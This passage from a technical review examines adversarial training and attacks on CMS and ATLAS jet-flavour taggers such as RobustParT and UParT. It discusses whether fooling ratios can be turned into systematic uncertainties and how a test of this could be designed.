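CMS next used adversarial training with NGM for RobustParT, a version of Particle Transformer. In the commissioning study, CMS compared it with DeepJet and with ParticleNet, a graph network trained without perturbed jets. Before any scale factors were applied, RobustParT agreed "slightly better" with data in four of the five selections. In the fifth, which is rich in charm jets, agreement was reasonable for all three taggers.

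This is weaker evidence than the DeepJet comparison because CMS judged the agreement from plots, and the taggers differ in design as well as training. RobustParT still had the same kind of disagreement as the other taggers in those four selections, with a peak in the wrong place and a downward trend in the ratio of data to simulation.

Sarkar reports that R-NGM training made UParT, RobustParT's successor, substantially more robust to attacks than nominal training did, for both bottom and charm tagging. CMS found this in simulated proton collisions, and again in simulated lead collisions after retraining the network for them.

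The updated version, UParT v2, also uses adversarial training. The CMS Collaboration's *Flavour tagging performance of the updated Unified Particle Transformer algorithm* (2025) compares the efficiencies of five taggers for bottom jets in simulated top-quark events:

| Share of other jets that pass | DeepJet | ParticleNet | RobustParT | UParT | UParT v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.6% | 95.2% | 90.9% | 95.1% | 95.5% |
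| 1% | 82.8% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 85.4% | 85.9% |
| 0.1% | 66.7% | 70.6% | 68.7% | 71.8% | 73.4% |
| 0.01% | 48.5% | 51.2% | 53.0% | 56.5% | 59.6% |

UParT v2 is the best at every threshold, but adversarial training probably isn't the reason, because UParT v1 used it too. Between the two versions, CMS increased the number of parameters from 2 million to 5.7 million and the number of training jets from about 30 million to about 70 million. It also changed the optimiser and parts of the architecture. CMS found that efficiency rises strongly with the size of both the network and the training sample. Kashko (2026), in *Scaling Laws for the Unified Particle Transformer in Heavy-Flavour Tagging*, varied both over a wide range. Such measurements can show how much scale alone should improve performance in simulation, but agreement with real data has to be measured separately.

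RobustParT does worse than DeepJet at the two loosest thresholds, despite its more powerful architecture. This could be because it was trained without the mixed loss that UParT uses to preserve nominal performance. However, the taggers also differ in other ways, so we can't tell from the table whether the loss is responsible.

The simulation used for training also changed. In June 2023, 27 modules in two layers of the CMS pixel detector stopped working, leaving a gap of about 0.4 radians around the beam. CMS trained UParT v2 on simulation that includes this gap. If v2 agrees better with later data than the first version does, the more accurate detector simulation could be the reason.

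CMS used UParT on real lead collisions in *Measurement of the top quark pair production cross section in PbPb collisions* (2026). UParT's misidentification rate was less than a tenth of the previous tagger's. CMS attributes the improvement to the transformer architecture and to the use of individual particles as inputs, where the older tagger relied mainly on summary quantities. CMS does not mention adversarial training as a cause.

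### Missing scale factors

A scale factor measures what matters to an analysis more directly than a histogram comparison does. *Run 3 performance and advances in heavy-flavor jet tagging in CMS* (Sarkar, 2024) describes how CMS derives scale factors, either as a single correction for each threshold or as a correction to the whole distribution of a score. In its worked example, which applies ParticleNet to data from late 2022, the corrections brought the simulated scores much closer to the data. They also showed that ParticleNet separates bottom from light jets somewhat less well in real data than the uncorrected simulation predicts.

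Sarkar (2025), in *Machine learning in online and offline reconstruction and identification with CMS*, describes UParT as the tagger CMS uses for offline analysis and says its adversarial training is meant to make it robust to mismodelling, but gives no scale factors for UParT and reports no test of this robustness on data. The CMS note on v2 covers only simulation. Seidel (2026), in *Physics Objects in CMS Run 3*, writes that CMS has successfully commissioned its new taggers, but the commissioning study cited for this covers DeepJet, ParticleNet and RobustParT, not UParT.

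None of these CMS results compares UParT or RobustParT with a nominally trained version of the same network on real data. A full set of UParT scale factors would not replace that comparison, because even if they were all close to 1, nominal training might have done just as well.

Comparing CMS with ATLAS would not help either, because any difference between CMS's UParT and ATLAS's GN2 could come from the detector, the simulation or the network. ATLAS measurements still show how precise a test on real data could be. *Measurement of the b-jet identification efficiency in dileptonic tt̄ events* (2026) found correction factors for GN2 between 0.9 and 1.3, depending on the jet's momentum and score. The total uncertainty was about 1% for the highest scores and momenta above 60 GeV. A separate ATLAS measurement, *Simultaneous efficiency measurements of b- and c-jets in tt̄ events*, reached a precision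 better than 2% for bottom jets and 5% for charm jets at best.

### Do real events look like attacked ones?

Bechtle and colleagues used real data to test whether classifiers perform worse on real events because these events resemble adversarially perturbed ones. They did this with the detectors described in the previous section.

The researchers applied the detectors trained for the top-versus-W task to collisions that CMS recorded in 2012 and selected for containing a muon. They processed these events the same way as the simulated ones but used none of them for training. On average, the detectors accepted nearly the same share of real events as of nominal simulated events, around 80% even at strict thresholds. The share varied more between training runs for real events than for simulated ones.

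Bechtle and colleagues conclude that real events acting as adversarial examples probably cannot by themselves explain the loss of performance on real data. The result limits how many real events can resemble CONSERVAttack's output. Suppose a detector accepts 80% of nominal events and 10% of perturbed ones. If 10% of the real events resembled perturbed ones, it would accept 73% of the real sample. If the shares of real and simulated events it accepts differ by less than two percentage points, at most about 3% of real events can resemble perturbed ones, provided the detector treats the rest like nominal simulation.

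The simulation could still be inaccurate. The detector learned to recognise the traces of one attack, and a miscalibrated tracker might not leave the same traces. The two samples also contain different physics, because real events with a muon come from many processes besides top and W pairs. A detector that accepts both samples equally often may therefore be insensitive to ordinary differences between them. The larger variation between runs suggests that real events differ from simulated ones in some way that affects the detectors, although not consistently in one direction.

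A network trained directly to distinguish real from simulated events, like the domain output in domain adaptation, would be a better test of the simulation. Both methods need the real and simulated samples to have similar compositions.

The detector result also does not rule out that adversarial training helps. Training on FGSM jets improved DeepJet's agreement with data, even though those jets are not realistic either. The detector result does suggest that if training on CONSERVAttack events helps, it is probably not because real events contain the same perturbations.

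### A decisive test

The DeepJet study already has the right basic design, because only the training method differs between the two versions. A decisive test would apply this design to a current tagger and measure scale factors:

1. Train the same network on the same simulated jets with nominal training and with R-NGM. Add a third version trained on random shifts of the same size, to check whether the search for harmful shifts is necessary.
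2. Repeat each training with at least five sets of starting weights, and use the same five sets for all three methods.
3. Choose the attack size and the final epoch using simulation or one data-taking period, then fix them before looking at the test data.
4. Match the nominal AUC as closely as possible, and set each threshold to give the same bottom efficiency in simulation.
5. Measure the scale factors for bottom, charm and light jets with the same real events and the same method for every version.
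6. Use the results to compare how well each version separates the flavours in real data.

Using the same events makes the comparison more precise than the individual scale factors. Suppose nominal training gives a bottom-jet scale factor of 0.95 and adversarial training gives 0.96, each with an uncertainty of 0.01. If the uncertainties were independent, the difference would have an uncertainty of 0.014 and would mean little. Many of the errors affect both measurements in the same way, however. With a correlation of 0.9, the uncertainty on the difference falls to

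$$0.01\sqrt{2(1-0.9)}\approx0.0045,$$

and the difference is a little over two standard deviations. Analysts would have to calculate the correlation by repeating both measurements with each changed simulation.

A scale factor closer to 1 would mean that the simulation predicts the tagger's efficiency better, but a smaller uncertainty would be more valuable because analyses can already correct for a value of 0.95. If adversarial training made the tagger less sensitive to the choice of shower and hadronisation model, it could reduce this uncertainty, as Stein hopes. The test should therefore report each version's scale factor with its full uncertainty.

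Better agreement also helps little if the tagger loses too much separating power. If the adversarially trained version has better scale factors but accepts twice as many real light jets at the same real bottom efficiency, most analyses would do better with the nominal version. If all versions have the same scale factors and separating power, robustness to attacks has not helped on real data.

CMS could also use the loss of the pixel modules in 2023 to test the training against a known error. All three versions would be trained on simulation of the intact detector and applied to data recorded after the loss. The simulation would be wrong in a large, well-understood way for jets pointing towards the gap, and jets elsewhere would serve as a comparison. The test would be demanding because missing measurements can change the number of reconstructed tracks, which the attacks usually keep fixed.

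Researchers outside the experiments could try a simpler version of this check. The thesis *Novel jet flavour tagging algorithms exploiting adversarial deep learning techniques* (2024) converted CERN open data into the first public flavour-tagging dataset that contains both simulated and recorded jets of this type in a format suited to machine learning. They could use it to repeat the DeepJet comparison with several starting weights and proper uncertainties, though this would not replace a full calibration by CMS.

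## Turning fooling ratios into a systematic uncertainty

An analysis reports a physical quantity, such as a signal rate, with an uncertainty. A fooling ratio is only the share of events whose predicted class changes, so analysts need a way to convert it into an uncertainty on that quantity. The papers on CONSERVAttack and the attack with uncertainty limits each propose a method.

*A guide for deploying Deep Learning in LHC searches* (Nachman, 2019) distinguishes loss of precision from bias, which helps in judging both proposals. A poorly trained classifier makes a measurement less precise, but the result is biased only if the simulation wrongly predicts how many events pass the threshold. Analysts estimate this bias by keeping the network fixed and changing its inputs. Retraining the network instead tests how close it is to the best possible classifier.

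### Comparing the remaining fooling ratio with known uncertainties

Bechtle and colleagues propose the following workflow:

1. Train a classifier on nominal simulation and attack it with CONSERVAttack.
2. Train a detector to distinguish perturbed events from nominal ones.
3. Remove the events that the detector flags and recalculate the fooling ratio.
4. Compare this corrected ratio with the uncertainties from known physical sources. Also compare the share of flagged events in real data with the share in simulation.
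5. If the corrected ratio is within the known uncertainties and the two shares agree, add nothing.
6. Otherwise, look for errors in the simulation or missing uncertainties. Consider an additional uncertainty only if this search finds no physical cause.

On the Higgs task, the corrected ratio was 0.05–0.08. Bechtle and colleagues do not compare it with a list of known uncertainties. The comparison would be difficult because a fooling ratio counts changes in both directions, while the uncertainty on an efficiency describes a net change.

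Step 5 also assumes that known uncertainties cover an unknown error of the same size. But if a known and an unknown error are independent and each contributes a 3% uncertainty to the signal yield, the total uncertainty is 4.2%. Leaving out the unknown error would then make the result look too precise.

The workflow also lacks the harder test described earlier, a new attack aimed at the classifier and the detector together.

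### Measuring the change in performance

In their 2026 paper on hidden systematics, Flek and colleagues describe two versions of their estimate. The first retrains the classifier on a mixture of nominal and perturbed events, then compares it with the nominally trained classifier on nominal test events. The second keeps the nominal classifier and compares its performance on nominal and perturbed events. They recommend the second as the practical procedure.

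The table shows signal efficiencies for both versions and for simple selections with fixed thresholds. The last column is calculated from the published efficiencies, treating their uncertainties as independent.

| Task | Simple selection, nominal to perturbed | Nominal network, nominal to perturbed | Change for nominal network | Retrained minus nominal network, on nominal events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
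| Top pairs against W pairs | 39.4% to 39.4% | 60.0% to 58.0% | −2.0 ± 0.5 points | +0.3 ± 0.6 points |
| Quark against gluon jets | 57.1% to 56.3% | 79.4% to 78.1% | −1.3 ± 0.3 points | +1.2 ± 0.4 points |
| Missing transverse energy | 40.5% to 40.1% | 49.0% to 48.0% | −1.1 ± 0.4 points | −1.0 ± 0.4 points |

The two versions disagree on two of the three tasks. For top pairs, retraining hardly changed the efficiency on nominal events, although the nominal network was clearly sensitive to the perturbations. For quark jets, retraining improved the efficiency, perhaps because the mixture contained twice as many training events. By Nachman's distinction, the retraining difference reflects the classifier's quality, and only the fixed-network version estimates a possible bias.

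Flek and colleagues conclude that the simple selections are much less sensitive than the networks. The evidence is clear for top pairs but weak for quark jets, where the simple selection lost 1.4% of its nominal efficiency and the network lost 1.6%. The simple selection also accepts 57% of quark jets and 51% of gluon jets, so it barely separates them and has little performance to lose.

### From flipped events to event yields

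The efficiencies above are for a fixed background rejection. A real analysis chooses its threshold in advance, so an error in the simulation can change the amounts of both signal and background that pass.

Suppose $n_{\mathrm{out}}$ of the $N$ events in a class drop below the threshold and $n_{\mathrm{in}}$ rise above it. The fooling ratio and the change in yield are

$$F=\frac{n_{\mathrm{in}}+n_{\mathrm{out}}}{N},\qquad \Delta n=n_{\mathrm{in}}-n_{\mathrm{out}}.$$

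The yield can therefore change by anything from $-FN$ to $+FN$. If the nominal efficiency is $\epsilon$, the largest relative change is $F/\epsilon$.

Take an analysis that selects 700 of 1,000 signal events and 500 of 10,000 background events. The table shows what happens if 2.5% of the events in one or both classes flip:

| Flips | Signal selected | Background selected | $S/\sqrt B$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
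| None | 700 | 500 | 31.3 | |
| 2.5% of each class, all harmful | 675 | 750 | 24.6 | −21% |
| 2.5% of signal only, all harmful | 675 | 500 | 30.2 | −4% |
| 2.5% of background only, all harmful | 700 | 750 | 25.6 | −18% |
| 2.5% of each class, equally in both directions | 700 | 500 | 31.3 | 0% |

The same fooling ratio can thus correspond to a 21% loss or no loss. The background matters most here because only 5% of it passes, so the flips raise its yield by half, while they lower the signal yield by less than 4%.

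Fooling ratios also usually count changes of the predicted class, but an analysis may select events at a much stricter threshold. The uncertainty estimate should count the events that cross that threshold.

Treating the extra background as an uncertainty has a much larger effect than the loss of sensitivity in the table. Nachman's guide gives the significance with a background uncertainty $\sigma_B$ as

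$$\frac{S}{\sqrt{B+\sigma_B^2}}.$$

If the 250 additional events became a one-standard-deviation uncertainty, the significance would fall from 31.3 to about 2.8. If control data determined the background to within 5%, or 25 events, it would be about 21. (The formula assumes that the signal is much smaller than the background, so these figures are only a rough guide.)

### From event yields to a measured quantity

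A change in yield must also be propagated through the rest of the analysis. Gambhir, LeBlanc and Zhou (2025) show how large the effect on a final result can be in *The Pareto frontier of resilient jet tagging*. They trained a small and a large network on quark and gluon jets from the simulator Pythia, then used the scores to estimate the share of quark jets in mixed samples. Both networks gave the right answer on Pythia jets but were far off on jets from Herwig, which stood in for real data.

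They then corrected the estimates with further networks that had learned to distinguish Pythia from Herwig jets:

| Network | True quark share | Estimate for Herwig jets | Estimate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.50 | 0.296 ± 0.007 | 0.529 ± 0.006 |
| Small | 0.50 | 0.336 ± 0.016 | 0.478 ± 0.017 |
| Large | 0.25 | 0.125 ± 0.005 | 0.305 ± 0.006 |
| Small | 0.25 | 0.157 ± 0.014 | 0.268 ± 0.013 |

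Gambhir and colleagues conclude that the large network remains biased after the correction and the small one does not. This is convincing for a true share of 0.25, where the large network's error is three times the small one's. For 0.50, the errors are similar (0.029 and 0.022), and the small network appears unbiased mainly because its uncertainty is larger. In both cases, the bias is visible only in the measured share, so studies that attack a tagger should also measure the effect on the final result.

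### What an attack can bound

Let $A$ be the shift in a result under the strongest attack tried, $W$ the shift under the worst allowed perturbation, and $R$ the shift caused by the simulator's real error. The damage from the attack is only what Nachman and Shimmin call a lower bound for the upper bound:

$$A\le W.$$

If the real error is one of the allowed perturbations, then $R\le W$ as well. But $R$ could still be larger or smaller than $A$. For example, an attack might shift the signal yield by 1% when the worst case is 4% and the real shift is 3%.

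Bechtle and colleagues describe their method as estimating an upper bound, and Flek and colleagues call their estimate conservative. Both descriptions are right only if the search comes close to the maximum and the allowed set contains the real error. If the real error changes the number of tracks and the attack keeps that number fixed, $R$ could exceed $W$.

Nachman and Shimmin argue that if an architecture repeatedly proves hard to attack, the current practice of ignoring some high-dimensional uncertainties becomes more credible. Failed attacks are stronger evidence if they use different search methods and at least one allows larger changes than expected.

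### A worst case has no probability

In a fit, a systematic uncertainty of 3% usually means that the true shift has about a 68% probability of being within 3%. An attack gives no such probability, and a real error would point in the most harmful direction only by coincidence.

In the earlier example with a weighted sum of 184 inputs, using the coordinated shift as one standard deviation would overstate the effect of independent errors by a factor of nearly 14. Scaling the attack to measurement uncertainties does not solve this. Flek and colleagues note that MiniFool's attack parameter has no statistical interpretation if the uncertainties or their correlations are unknown.

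One reply is that physicists already use uncertainties without a well-defined probability. Barlow, in *Systematic Errors*, gives the example of a calculation that stops after a few terms. Repeating it always gives the same answer, so physicists can't derive a probability from repeated measurements and have to use a subjective one. Barlow accepts this when the uncertainty is a small part of the total. Analysts could treat an attack the same way, provided they state the probability they assume and show how the result changes under other assumptions.

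Barlow also distinguishes evaluating an uncertainty from checking for mistakes. If a check passes, analysts should add nothing to the systematic uncertainty, because otherwise a more thorough analysis would have a larger uncertainty. If it fails, they should look for the cause, and include the discrepancy in the uncertainty only as a last resort. *Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes a similar rule at BaBar, an experiment that studied B mesons.

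Step 6 of the CONSERVAttack workflow follows this rule by putting the search for physical causes first. But Barlow's failed check is an observed discrepancy, whereas a high fooling ratio describes a hypothetical error. If analysts added the damage from an attack directly to the uncertainty, a better search algorithm would increase the uncertainty even though the detector and the data had not changed.

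### Counting the same error twice

Flek and colleagues set the limits of their attack from detector uncertainties, which an analysis normally includes already. Suppose the known variations of track momentum lower the signal yield from 700 to 685, and an attack that may use the same variations lowers it to 675. Adding the shifts of 15 and 25 events in quadrature gives 29, which is too large because the shift of 25 already covers the known variations. It would be better to start from the most harmful known variation and report the additional shift, here 10 events.

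In flavour tagging, scale factors already include the effect of unknown errors on the tagger's efficiency. An additional uncertainty from an attack would therefore make sense only for the extrapolation from the calibration sample to the jets in the analysis.

### When training hides an uncertainty

Making a classifier less sensitive to one variation can reduce the estimated uncertainty without reducing the true uncertainty. *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties* (Ghosh and Nachman, 2021) shows this for a different kind of adversarial training, which uses a second network.

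They trained a classifier to separate W jets from ordinary jets using seven inputs. At a signal efficiency of 10%, its background rejection differed by about 40% between Pythia and Herwig. They then trained another version against a second network that learned to distinguish the two simulators. The difference fell to about 20%, which an analyst would normally take as a smaller uncertainty. But the difference between Pythia and a third simulator, Sherpa, stayed nearly the same, so an analyst with only Pythia and Herwig would have underestimated the uncertainty.

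Their second example separates events with a single top quark from events with a W boson and jets. The simulation depends on an arbitrary scale, which physicists vary up or down by a factor of two to estimate the effect of missing terms in the calculation. Adversarial training cut the sensitivity to this scale by at least half, but it also roughly halved the background rejection. When Ghosh and Nachman added the next term for the single-top events, the rejection changed at least as much as it did without adversarial training.

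The same could happen with adversarial perturbations. If analysts train a classifier or detector on events from one attack and use the same attack to estimate the remaining uncertainty, the estimate will fall even if the classifier is still sensitive to real errors. In the CONSERVAttack workflow, this could lower the corrected ratio enough for analysts to conclude that they need no additional uncertainty.

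The training is still useful, as the tests by Rothen and colleagues on a second simulator showed, but the uncertainty should be estimated with variations that were not used in training.

Some differences between simulators would also remain under any training method. Butter, Dillon and colleagues (2022), in *Performance versus Resilience in Modern Quark-Gluon Tagging*, trained a tagger on Pythia and measured an AUC of 0.900 on Pythia jets and 0.804 on Herwig jets. Training on Herwig itself raised the AUC on Herwig jets only to 0.833. Most of the gap therefore arises because quark and gluon jets are more alike in Herwig, mainly in their number of particles. This number is also the most useful input, so a tagger that ignored it would lose much of its separating power. Butter and colleagues consider adversarial approaches unlikely to cover the full theory uncertainty.

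Ghosh and Nachman advise against removing the dependence on theory uncertainties until physicists know the complete set of independent sources behind them. *Beyond Scale Variations* (2024) proposes a way to build such a set for calculations that stop after a few terms. It gives each independent source its own parameter, which affects all predictions together. A fit can then treat these parameters like experimental uncertainties. Hadronisation models would still need a separate solution.

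### What an analysis can report today

The total uncertainty should come from scale factors where they exist, and otherwise from known variations of the simulation with the classifier held fixed. *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* shows how to use such variations without real data. ATLAS shifted the measured particles in each jet by known detector uncertainties and compared samples with different shower and hadronisation models. ATLAS describes the resulting uncertainties as good enough for comparing taggers but too approximate for a physics analysis.

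An attack belongs next to this total, as a robustness test. Flek and colleagues likewise describe their estimate as an envelope within the assumed uncertainties, not as a bias that exists in nature. A useful report of such a test would include:

- the allowed changes to each input, and the errors that the attack cannot reproduce;
- the search methods and number of steps, with random shifts of the same size for comparison;
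- the numbers of signal and background events that enter and leave the selection at the threshold used;
- the change in the measured quantity or limit;
- the result for at least one simulator or variation that played no part in training.

If the attack changes the result by more than the known uncertainties, the perturbed events may suggest a physical cause. Analysts can then measure its effect in a validation region and include it as an ordinary uncertainty. If they find no cause, they can choose a different threshold or a classifier less sensitive to the attack. Adding an uncertainty based on the attack is the last resort, and the paper should then give the result both with and without that uncertainty.

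For the analysis in the example, the report could read: "Within the stated limits on track measurements, the strongest of three attacks lowered the selected signal from 700 to 675 events and raised the background from 500 to 750. Random shifts of the same size changed neither yield by more than 1%. The total uncertainty does not include these shifts." (The figure for random shifts is invented.)
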